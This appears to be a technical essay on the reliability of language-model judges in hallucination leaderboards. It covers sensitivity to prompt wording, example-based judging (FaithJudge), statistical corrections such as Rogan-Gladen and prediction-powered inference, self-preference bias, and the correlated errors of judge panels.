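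GPT-4o's good results with a yes-or-no prompt are surprising after the FACTS test, where it missed nearly everything when asked for a single verdict. The reason may be that most of these datasets contain fairly short summaries, while FACTS Grounding calls for long responses, which give a judge more sentences to miss. Another possible reason is that Luo and colleagues' prompt states that all the information in the summary must have support, which the FACTS single-verdict template doesn't spell out. Nobody has tested either explanation.

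Judging sentence by sentence can multiply false alarms, as checking claim by claim does. For *Averaging Bias*, an annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries without seeing the judges' verdicts. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and Llama 3.1 8B on up to 29%. Some of these mistakes don't change the verdict on the summary, because a judge that misses one of two unsupported sentences still fails the summary for the other.

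### Rewording the same request

The FACTS templates give the judge different procedures, so they can't show how much the wording alone matters. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested the effect of wording on 25 judges, many of them recent. In one task, the judge had to decide whether each of 250 statements was true. It received every statement with two instructions meant to be equivalent, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?"

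Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the researchers repeated each prompt and measured how often the judge gave the same verdict. They then took the difference between that rate and the judge's rate of agreement across the two wordings. Claude Haiku, for example, gave the same verdict on every repeat but on only 95.6% of the reworded prompts, a difference of 4.4 percentage points.

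The average loss was 5.7 points across the 24 judges that were consistent enough to assess. It ranged from 1.2 for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 14.0 for Mistral's Magistral Small. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 1.6 points, while an older Gemini Flash model lost 10.0. However, some recent models did badly, and Bellibatlu and colleagues do not claim that newer models are steadier in general.

The loss was much larger, at 18.1 points, when judges rated the coherence of a summary from one to five. It fell to 7.4 when the researchers merged the five ratings into "high" and "low". This supports asking a judge a yes-or-no question, although the coherence task was still the least stable of the four.

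The change in 5.7% of verdicts is small compared with the swings in the FACTS test, which suggests that the procedure matters more than the phrasing, though the two studies used different models and tasks. The true-or-false statements in *JudgeSense* also had no source document, so the result may not apply to judging faithfulness. *JudgeSense* tested no OpenAI models, and nobody independently confirmed that the paired instructions mean the same thing.

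The figure also doesn't measure how much a hallucination rate would change. If as many verdicts change from "supported" to "unsupported" as in the other direction, the rate stays the same. The individual verdicts would still be unreliable, which matters more to someone checking a particular answer than to someone reading a leaderboard.

A language model prompted to judge can give different verdicts on identical prompts. On the true-or-false task, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same verdict on 90.8% of repeated prompts and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on 91.0%, although the researchers had turned off random variation in the models' output as far as the settings allow. Claude Haiku was perfectly consistent, but its consistency fell to 91.0% when they ran it through an agent program that sent the statements in batches of fifty. A trained classifier like HHEM gives the same verdict every time on the same input.

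### Showing the judge annotated responses

Instead of searching for better instructions, Tamber and colleagues gave the judge examples. Their method, FaithJudge, works as follows:

1. People annotate several models' responses to one source document. They mark and label the doubtful spans, as in FaithBench, and add short notes.
2. A new model responds to the same document.
3. The judge receives the document, the annotated responses and the new response, and decides whether the new response contains a hallucination.

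FaithBench suits this method because the judge can see nine annotated summaries of an article and judge the tenth. The figures below are balanced accuracy in percent, excluding borderline summaries.

| Judge | Strict FACTS prompt, no examples | FaithJudge | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9 | 60.8 | −0.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52.6 | 71.9 | +19.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 55.2 | 73.2 | +18.0 |
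| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6 | 77.5 | +10.9 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 79.5 | +13.6 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 68.8 | 84.0 | +15.2 |

The 68.8% was the best result on FaithBench for any method without such examples, including the trained classifiers. The same model reached 84.0% with them, so the improvement must come from the examples and the prompt around them. Only the smaller Llama did not improve, perhaps because it couldn't use such a long prompt.

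As Tamber and colleagues added more examples, the judge's sensitivity rose considerably and its specificity fell slightly. Judges without examples tend to be too lenient on this kind of material. The annotations in these examples show the judge which details of the article other models got wrong and how strict the human readers were.

Tamber and colleagues illustrate this strictness with a news article about an explosion at a Chinese chemical plant. The article called the chemical paraxylene "reportedly carcinogenic", but a summary by the model Grok-3 called it "carcinogenic", and the judge failed the summary for this. The judge also flagged the summary for saying that an earlier explosion had caused no casualties or leaks, when the article said only that there were no reports of any. A single-verdict prompt easily misses such changes in how strongly a claim is stated.

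The judge's third objection is weaker. The summary said that the plant "was relocated from Xiamen", while the article said that the government had planned to build it in Xiamen and moved it after protests. The judge was right that the plant had never stood there, but the article itself uses the word "relocate", and many readers would accept the phrase.

FaithBench consists of hard cases, so results on it probably overstate how much the examples help. Tamber and colleagues also used FaithJudge on RAGTruth, which has annotated responses from six older models. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy rose from 80.3% to 84.9% on ordinary summaries and from 81.6% to 85.4% on answers to questions. The gain was larger, from 75.1% to 85.1%, on business descriptions that models wrote from structured data.

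FaithJudge's ranking of the ten models was also closer to the human ranking than that of Vectara's HHEM leaderboard. With all three FaithBench labels counted as hallucinations, FaithJudge disagreed with the human ranking on 6 of the 45 pairs of models, and the HHEM leaderboard disagreed on 16. This comparison favours FaithJudge, because it ranked the models on the same articles as the annotators and was given their notes on the other summaries.

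### What FaithJudge can't do

FaithJudge's greatest limitation is that it works only where people have already annotated responses to the source document. Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025), the leaderboard built on the method, tests each model on 511 responses in summarizing, answering questions and describing data. Vectara would need people to annotate several summaries of each of the 7,731 articles in its main leaderboard before it could use FaithJudge on them. A company would need the same kind of annotation to check answers about its own new documents.

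The 511 sources are also public, so developers could train on them. But Vectara publishes the models' responses and the judge's verdicts and reasoning, so outsiders can look for mistakes, which they can't do with the second version of the main leaderboard.

Even the best judge missed nearly a fifth of the FaithBench summaries with unwanted content. Tamber and colleagues found some errors in the human annotations, which would explain some of these misses. They also report that the judge flagged too few summaries by Command-R, Mistral and Qwen, the three models that people had ranked last. FaithJudge therefore probably understates the gap between the weakest models and the rest.

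The method becomes outdated as its examples and its judge do. The annotated responses in RAGTruth come from models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and they may be poor guides to the subtler errors of current models. In July 2025 Vectara still listed o3-mini, which OpenAI released that January, as the judge. Tamber and colleagues always intended to replace it with a stronger model, and a newer judge may well beat 84.0%. But leaderboard scores from the old and new judges would not be comparable until somebody ran the new judge on every stored response, including those from models no longer in use.

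## How judge errors change the reported rate

If we know how often a judge model errs, we can calculate how much its mistakes change the reported hallucination rate. The error rates Google has published for its current FACTS Grounding judges imply that a model with no unsupported content would score only about 78%.

### From the true rate to the flagged rate

Suppose a model writes 1,000 summaries and 50 of them contain unsupported content. The judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 40 of the 50 unsupported summaries and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 supported ones. The leaderboard therefore reports a hallucination rate of 13.5%, when the true rate is 5%. (All the hallucination rates in this section are shares of responses.)

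If p is the true rate and q is the flagged rate, then:

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The part before the plus sign is the unsupported responses that the judge catches, and the part after it is the false alarms. Solving for p gives:

p = (q − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, (0.135 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.05, which is the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for using an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judge models. The "true" rate here is the rate human labels would give, so any mistakes in those labels affect it too.

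The table shows what the same judge would do with 1,000 responses at different true rates.

| True rate | Unsupported responses caught | False alarms | Flagged rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 10.7% | 7% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 13.5% | 30% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 24.0% | 67% |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 45.0% | 89% |

When the true rate is low, most flags are false alarms because most of the responses being judged are supported. If a model's true rate fell from 5% to 1%, a drop of four fifths, its flagged rate would fall only from 13.5% to 10.7%. When the true rate is high, misses outnumber false alarms, so the flagged rate is too low. For this judge, the two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of 33%.

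The formula also applies to Vectara's leaderboard, where the best rate when the second version launched was 3.3%. HHEM can't have wrongly flagged much more than 3.3% of that model's supported summaries, or the rate would have been higher. But the figure doesn't limit how many hallucinations HHEM could have missed. If HHEM caught 59% of them, as HHEM-2.3 did for shorter meetings in Vectara's comparison, and raised no false alarms, the true rate was 5.6%.

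Judge errors also shrink the differences between models. If the judge has the same error rates on two models, the gap between their flagged rates is the true gap multiplied by Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The judge in the table has a J of 0.7, so a true gap of 15 points, between 5% and 20%, shrinks to 10.5. J also equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. HHEM-2.1-Open's balanced accuracy averaged 65.8% in Tamber and colleagues' comparison, which gives a J of 0.32. A leaderboard using a judge with that J would show less than a third of the true gap.

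If the judge has the same error rates for every model, its errors shrink the gap between models but don't change their ranking. Suppose instead that model A has a true rate of 5% and model B one of 8%. The judge catches 80% of the unsupported responses from both, but it wrongly flags 12% of A's supported responses and only 5% of B's, because A rephrases its sources more freely. A's flagged rate is then 15.4% and B's is 11.0%, so B ranks higher despite being the worse model. Differences in response length could have the same effect, as could a judge's preference for its own company's models, which the next section examines.

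### The FACTS Grounding judge test

Google tested candidate judges for the second version of FACTS Grounding on 320 responses that people had labelled. *The FACTS Leaderboard* gives the ratio of supported to unsupported responses as 79:19, which doesn't add up to 100, but the published precision and recall of every judge fit 252 supported and 68 unsupported responses, a ratio of 79:21. The counts below are reconstructed from the published precision and recall.

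| Judge | Unsupported responses caught (of 68) | Supported responses wrongly flagged (of 252) | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, new prompt | 46 (67.6%) | 69 (27.4%) | 35.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 33 (48.5%) | 42 (16.7%) | 23.4% |
| GPT-5, older prompt | 19 (27.9%) | 18 (7.1%) | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, older prompt | 19 (27.9%) | 54 (21.4%) | 22.8% |

People found unsupported content in 21.3% of the responses. GPT-5 flagged 115 responses with the new prompt, making its reported rate far too high, and 37 with the older one, making it far too low. The 2024 template test showed similar swings.

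Google chose the judges in the first two rows for the leaderboard because they had the highest macro-F1. With the new prompt, GPT-5 caught more than twice as many unsupported responses, which is an important improvement, but it also raised 51 more false alarms. Its plain accuracy fell from 79.1% to 71.6%, below the 78.8% that a judge would get by passing every response.

Gemini's flagged rate was only about 2 points above the human one, but 42 of the 75 responses it flagged were supported. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came even closer to the human rate, even though only 19 of its 73 flags were right and picking 73 responses at random would have found about 16 unsupported ones. Its rate was close because its misses and false alarms happened to be almost equal in number. An evaluator who compared only the four judges' totals with the human total would have chosen Claude.

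### A ceiling of about 78%

In the test, GPT-5 passed 72.6% of the supported responses and Gemini passed 83.3%. If these rates held on the leaderboard, which averages the two judges' scores, a model that gave only supported, non-evasive responses would score 78.0%. Google does not report this figure, which is calculated from the published table.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best published grounding score in December 2025, at 74.2%. The Aggregate Digest's newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed GPT-5.2 as the leader in March 2026, with 76.2%. Both scores are just below the calculated ceiling. *The FACTS Leaderboard* says its suite of four benchmarks leaves "considerable headroom for future progress", but much of the apparent headroom in the grounding benchmark may come from the judge's false alarms.

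The Rogan-Gladen correction shows the same effect on hallucination rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 25.8% of responses and GPT-5 on 30.4%. Correcting for the judges' average error rates, and ignoring the deduction for evasive answers, gives 10.5% and 23.2%. The gap grows from 4.6 points to nearly 13 because the correction divides it by the two judges' average J, which is only 0.36.

These corrected figures shouldn't replace the published ones, because there is good evidence that the error rates don't carry over to every model. In the test, the judges passed an average of 41.9% of the unsupported responses, so a model that never wrote a supported response should still score about 42%. But o4-mini scored 29.3% and o3 scored 36.2%, which the correction would turn into a hallucination rate of 116%. Evasive answers probably explain part of the shortfall, but in 2024 Jacovi and colleagues put the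 deduction for them at no more than 5%. The 42% minimum is also a rough estimate, because it rests on 68 responses. Even allowing for both, o4-mini's score would fit only if nearly everything it wrote was unsupported, which is hard to believe. More likely, the judges flagged its responses more readily than those in the test.

The ceiling has a margin of error of 4 or 5 points, so the true ceiling could be 74% or 82%. Google also picked the two judges from 13 combinations of model and prompt by their results on these same 320 responses, so they probably perform a little worse than the table suggests. If that means more false alarms, the ceiling would be lower.

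The score also depends on the responses being judged, and the paper doesn't name the models that wrote the test responses. Short answers give judges less to flag, so a concise and perfectly faithful model might score well above 78%.

Mistakes in the human labels could raise the ceiling considerably. Atasoy and colleagues found many missed errors in the labels of older datasets. If 30 of the responses that both FACTS judges "wrongly" flagged did contain unsupported content, the ceiling would be 88.5%. Google could settle much of this by having people recheck the false alarms (at most 111).

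### What the confidence intervals leave out

Google publishes Gemini 2.5 Pro's score as 74.2 ± 2.0, a 95% confidence interval. If the test were repeated with different requests, about 95 of 100 intervals built this way would contain the true value. The textbook formula for a percentage based on 1,719 responses gives almost the same margin, ±2.1. The published interval therefore seems to cover only sampling noise, the chance variation in which requests ended up in the test, and not errors in the judge's verdicts.

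Adding requests would narrow the interval around a score without bringing it closer to the true score. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o scored the same 860 responses from o1-preview 19 points apart. The published margins were 3.1 and 3.3 points, so at least one of the intervals must be wrong. The leaderboard's average for o1-preview, before the deduction for evasive answers, had a margin of 2.3 points.

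Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that wrongly passed 30% of incorrect responses and wrongly failed 10% of correct ones. They ran 10,000 trials with 1,000 responses each at a range of true accuracies. The ordinary 95% interval almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the two kinds of error nearly cancelled.

Their remedy is to correct the score and widen the interval to reflect uncertainty about the judge. People label a small sample of responses, the judge's verdicts on that sample give estimates of its sensitivity and specificity, and the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

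[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/s + p² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/u] / J²

Here n is the number of responses with only a judge's verdict, and s and u are the numbers of supported and unsupported responses in the labelled sample. The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. The published method also adjusts slightly for small samples. Because the formula divides by J², halving J at least doubles the margin of error.

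If the earlier judge flags 13.5% of 1,719 responses, the ordinary interval is 13.5% ± 1.6 percentage points, which excludes the true rate of 5%. If people have also labelled 100 supported and 100 unsupported responses, the corrected interval is 5% ± 8.3 points. This interval includes the true rate, but it is too wide to distinguish a model that never hallucinates from one with a rate of 13%.

Nearly all the extra width comes from the specificity, because a small error in it affects the 95% of responses that are supported. A sample of 180 supported and 20 unsupported responses would reduce the margin to 6.5 points. Lee and colleagues give a procedure for finding a good split from a pilot sample of about ten responses of each kind. In their simulations, the corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

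They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models they studied, and the intervals contained the true rate at least 95% of the time. However, the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average, too wide to separate the leading models on most rankings.

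### When people alone would do better

If people have to label 200 responses anyway, an evaluator could just report the share those people found unsupported. At a true rate of 5%, the margin of error for 200 randomly chosen responses is 3.0 percentage points, less than half the margin for the judge's corrected rate.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge beats human labels alone, assuming that judging more responses costs nothing. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the judge doesn't help at any true rate unless both are above about 85%. At 90% it helps only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%, and at 95% only between 6% and 94%. For a model with a true rate of 2%, both would have to exceed 98%. The leading models on Vectara's leaderboard have low rates, and the FACTS judges are far below 85% on at least one of the two measures.

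Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 and other strong models came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1 mini met it.

The correction is most useful with a good judge and a huge number of items. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often pairs of comments from different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. There were 65,704 pairs, too many for people to read, so GPT-5.4 judged them all. On 164 labelled pairs, it had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The specificity is based on three false alarms in 94 dissimilar pairs, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 1% to 9%. This uncertainty matters a great deal if similar pairs are rare. The paper notes that the method assumes the judge's error rates are constant across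 all the pairs.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity. It subtracts the human rate from the judge's rate on the labelled sample, then subtracts that difference from the judge's rate on the remaining responses. Suppose people found unsupported content in 10 of 200 labelled responses (5%) and the judge flagged 27 of the same 200 (13.5%). The judge's rate was 8.5 percentage points too high, so a flagged rate of 13.5% on the remaining responses would be corrected to 5%.

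A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and uses the judge only to adjust it. Suppose people find a rate of 6% in the sample, and the judge flags 15% of the sample but only 13.5% of the other responses. The sample was probably a little worse than average, so the method lowers the 6% by a fraction of the 1.5-point difference. The fraction depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the human ones. With the earlier judge and a true rate of 5%, the best fraction is about a quarter, which gives an estimate of 5.6%. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the human ones, the fraction falls to zero and the estimate is just the human rate.

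*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods and proves that, in large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction. The margins below come from applying the paper's formulas to the same judge, with 200 labelled responses and 1,719 unlabelled ones, all chosen at random.

| Method | Margin at a true rate of 5% | Margin at a true rate of 30% |
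|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±3.0 | ±6.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±6.5 | ±7.3 |
| PPI | ±4.6 | ±5.5 |
| PPI++ | ±2.7 | ±4.8 |

PPI++ is the best choice in both columns, but the judge contributes very little at 5%, where its 1,719 verdicts are worth about as much as 43 more human labels. At 30%, they are worth about 150 more human labels.

The disadvantage of PPI and PPI++ is that the labelled responses must be a random sample of the ones being scored. Suppose an evaluator reuses an old labelled set in which half the responses are unsupported. The judge would flag 45% of them, 5 points below the true rate. PPI would therefore add 5 points to the new model's flagged rate of 13.5%, giving 18.5% when the true rate is 5%. Lee and colleagues found this kind of bias in simulations where the labelled set and the test set had different true rates. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give the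 right answer, because it requires only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity be the same on both sets.

Correcting the reported rate also requires judge error rates measured on similar texts, and this condition is hard to meet. A judge's error rates on FaithBench's hard cases, for example, would be much too high for ordinary news articles, so a correction based on them would be inaccurate.

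*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that Rogan-Gladen also requires a judge that is better than chance. The paper proposes an alternative based on constrained maximum likelihood, which looks for the rates that best explain the data while keeping the judge's errors within set limits. For Rogan-Gladen, a judge only slightly better than chance is nearly as bad as one that guesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a J of about 0.07 in the FACTS test, so the correction would turn a 1-point error in its flagged rate into a 15-point error.

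### Corrections that reverse a comparison

Measuring a judge's error rates once and using them for all the models avoids the expense of labelling a new sample for each, but it can make a wrong ranking worse. Fiedler (2026) shows this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. He compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in academic subjects. The correct answers are known, so he could check each estimate. The judges tested factuality by marking answers right or wrong, but the same arithmetic applies to hallucination rates.

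Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. These are the estimates of its lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
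| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Both judges marked Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma's. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen and 0.09 on Gemma. The raw verdicts therefore wrongly put Qwen ahead, and the shared correction magnified the error by dividing it by a small J, which produced intervals far from the true value. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed this false precision but left intervals too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it made the lead about three times too large.

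Fiedler suggests checking J for each model before trusting a correction, and being wary if it is low or differs between models. These checks would have clearly revealed the problem in biology, but they are less reliable when two models are nearly tied. On mathematics questions, Gemma was actually ahead by only 0.3 points, and the judge, Gemma 4 31B, judged both models about equally well (J was 0.64 for one and 0.67 for the other). The shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ put it 0.8 points behind, with an interval that included the true difference.

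Fiedler recommends that anyone publishing judged scores report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals, how J differs between the models compared, and what the intervals on the scores cover. Google's published test pools all 320 responses, so it can't show whether the judges err equally on different models. Vectara has not published human-checked error rates for HHEM-2.3 on the articles in its current leaderboard.

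Labelling 200 responses from each of the 15 models in the December 2025 FACTS table would take 3,000 labels. At the $4 that Min and colleagues paid for each biography, that would cost $12,000, though long documents would probably cost more. Labelling as many responses from each of the more than 100 models on Vectara's leaderboard would cost at least $80,000.

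## Whether judges favour some models

A judge that fails many of a company's responses may be biased against that company, or it may be strict with everyone. Comparing its verdicts with those of other judges on the same responses shows which. In Google's 2024 results, the judges differed in strictness by as much as 15 percentage points, while they favoured their own responses by about 2 points on average.

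### Separating strictness from favouritism

On the public half of FACTS Grounding, GPT-4o passed 72.7% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, while Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 88.4% of them and Claude itself passed 87.7%. GPT-4o passed only 71.7% of its own responses, so its low pass rate for Claude doesn't suggest bias against a competitor. The table gives the pass rates that Jacovi and colleagues published for the three judges, before the deduction for evasive answers.

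| Responses from | Gemini judges | GPT-4o judges | Claude judges | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.2 | 76.0 | 83.6 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 71.7 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4 | 72.7 | 87.7 | 82.9 |
| Average | 88.4 | 73.5 | 83.5 | 81.8 |

Each row average reflects how highly the three judges together rated a model's responses, and each column average reflects how lenient a judge was. If judges differed only in leniency, each score would be close to its row average plus its column average, minus the overall average of 81.8. For Claude judging itself, that would be 82.9 + 83.5 − 81.8 = 84.6. Claude's actual score was 87.7, or 3.1 points higher. The same calculation for every cell gives these differences, in percentage points.

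| Responses from | Gemini judges | GPT-4o judges | Claude judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | **+0.3** | +1.1 | −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | +0.9 | **+0.8** | −1.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −1.2 | −1.9 | **+3.1** |

All three judges graded their own responses a little more generously than their general leniency would predict, but the difference is notable only for Claude. GPT-4o graded Gemini's responses slightly more generously than its own.

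The remainders understate the favouritism, because the bonus a judge gives its own responses also raises the averages we subtract. If every judge gave its own responses the same bonus, the remainder would be two thirds of that bonus, so the average remainder of 1.4 points implies a bonus of about 2.1 points. On the private half, the remainders are 0.3 for Gemini, 2.5 for GPT-4o and 1.1 for Claude, which implies an average bonus of 1.9 points. The average is fairly steady, but GPT-4o and Claude have changed places, so the figures for individual judges are not reliable.

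Jacovi and colleagues report that models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models, but they don't explain how they calculated this. In relative terms, 2.1 points is an increase of 2.6%, which is not far from their figure.

It is harder to tell whether the judges favoured other models from their own company. If we group all nine models in the 2024 table by company, the average advantage for own-company models disappears (−0.2 points on the public half and −0.6 on the private half). But GPT-4o was stricter with weaker responses. On the public half, it gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a pass rate 9 points lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro did as a judge, and o1-preview a pass rate 19 points lower. OpenAI had the three lowest-scoring models in the table, so GPT-4o's strictness could easily hide some favouritism towards them.

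### Three judges on the same 511 tasks

Tamber and colleagues ran a similar check on FaithJudge, the method that shows the judge other annotated responses to the same source. They had three models respond to the same 511 tasks, then had each model judge all the responses. These are the numbers of responses each judge flagged as hallucinated.

| Responses from | o3-mini judges | Gemini 2.0 Flash judges | Llama 4 Maverick judges |
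|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, had 64, 29 or 94 hallucinated responses depending on the judge. That is a hallucination rate of 12.5%, 5.7% or 18.4%. The ranking hardly changed, though. Llama was last under every judge, and the other two changed places only when Gemini was the judge. Gemini put o3-mini ahead of itself, by two responses.

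Llama may have favoured its own responses. They made up 40% of everything it flagged, compared with 48% of what o3-mini flagged and 55% of what Gemini flagged. However, a judge that raises more false alarms spreads its flags more evenly across models, and Llama flagged the most responses, so strictness could again be the explanation. Three models are too few to tell which explanation is right. The test does show that changing the judge can triple a hallucination rate with little effect on how the models rank.

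### A preference for itself, or for better answers

A model that rates its own answers highest may be biased, or its answers may be the best. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that differences in answer quality can badly distort measurements of bias. Models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared pairs of answers to open-ended requests, but never judged their own. When the researchers looked at one judge at a time, Qwen seemed to favour its family by 16.0 points and Yi not at all. But Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst. After comparing each judge with the others on the same answers, they found that Qwen and Yi each favoured their own family by 7.6 points. Across the four families, this bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

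Human ratings are another way to control for response quality. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) collected 5,364 responses from nine models and had three trained people rate each one. It estimated how much higher a judge scored its own responses than other models' responses with the same human rating, after allowing for the judge's general leniency. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own companies. Llama 3 8B gave its own responses lower scores, particularly on faithfulness, which the study measured separately. The effects were only around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1, but the gaps between leading models were about the same size.

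For most models, the bias was weaker in summarization than in open-ended questions. This is encouraging for hallucination leaderboards, although Spiliopoulou and colleagues caution that the summarization texts were older and the judges may have been trained on them. The human ratings are also an imperfect guide to quality, because the raters' agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect.

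More recent results are mixed. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank one another's answers to medical questions. Every judge favoured its own answers, including the judges whose answers were among the weakest. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. By contrast, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no detectable family preference in judgments of answers by Llama, Qwen and Sarvam models, after subtracting the human scores and the scores from judges in other families.

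One possible cause is familiarity. In Awuni and colleagues' study, each word or word fragment was about twice as predictable to a judge, on average, when the text came from the judge's own family. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. The researchers don't claim that predictability causes the bias, since a text might be predictable to a judge because it is well written. They also cite earlier work on tasks with checkable answers, where some apparent self-preference reflected better answers.

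When judging faithfulness, a model may also favour its own summaries because it repeats its own misreadings, a possibility that none of these studies isolates. A model that misreads a sentence when it writes a summary will probably misread it again when it judges the summary, and so pass the mistake without recognizing or preferring its own style. Hiding the models' names would not prevent this, but human labels would reveal it if they covered enough responses from the judge's own model to measure the judge's error rates on them separately.

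### What a panel can cure

Averaging several judges reduces each one's influence. If one judge adds 3 points to the score of its own company's model, the model's average rises by 1 point with three judges, or 1.5 points with two. But these bonuses can even out only between companies that have a judge on the panel. In the 2024 version of FACTS Grounding, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each had one. The current version has judges only from Google and OpenAI, so a model from Anthropic or xAI would get no such bonus.

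A panel can also correct mistakes if the judges make different ones. Suppose three judges are each right on 80% of responses. The majority will be right on 89.6% if their errors are independent, but only on 80%, the same as a single judge, if they always err on the same responses.

Kohli measured how far real judges are from independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 textual entailment problems, a task close to checking a summary against its source. A hundred people had already labelled each problem, and the most common label counted as correct. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth about this many independent judges:

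k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 problems, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On a second set of entailment problems, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%.

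Some of these shared errors may be defensible minority answers, since Kohli deliberately included many problems on which the human annotators had disagreed. But even where the annotators mostly agreed, a unanimous verdict would be weaker evidence than it appears if the judges share a mistaken rule. In this test the judges reported contradictions too readily, which accounted for about half of the problems that all nine got wrong.

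Even accurate judges can make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses where the better one was known. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company. A larger panel that included weaker models made more independent errors, but it was slightly less accurate than the panel of three (91.5% against 93.3%).

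Choosing the better of two responses is a different task from checking claims against a document, so the correlation could be higher or lower on a hallucination leaderboard. Google has published each FACTS judge's totals on its human-labelled test but not how often the judges missed the same unsupported response. If both judges miss an error, averaging their scores still gives the response full marks.

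### Why some leaderboards use one judge

Tamber and colleagues tried a panel of judge models for FaithJudge and decided against it. The table compares the balanced accuracy, in percent, of o3-mini alone with that of a majority vote of o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. In the FaithBench figures, borderline summaries count as unsupported.

| Task | o3-mini alone | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
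| RAGTruth, summaries | 84.9 | 88.0 |
| RAGTruth, answers to questions | 85.4 | 83.8 |
| RAGTruth, descriptions of data | 85.1 | 85.8 |
| FaithBench, summaries | 77.6 | 79.1 |

The panel gained less than a point on average and needed about three times as many calls to a judge. In another test on FaithBench, which left out the borderline summaries, o3-mini alone scored 84.0%, but a panel of o3-mini and three weaker models scored 80.2% because the weaker models outvoted it. Tamber and colleagues kept a single judge to save money, although they accept that using several might reduce individual bias.

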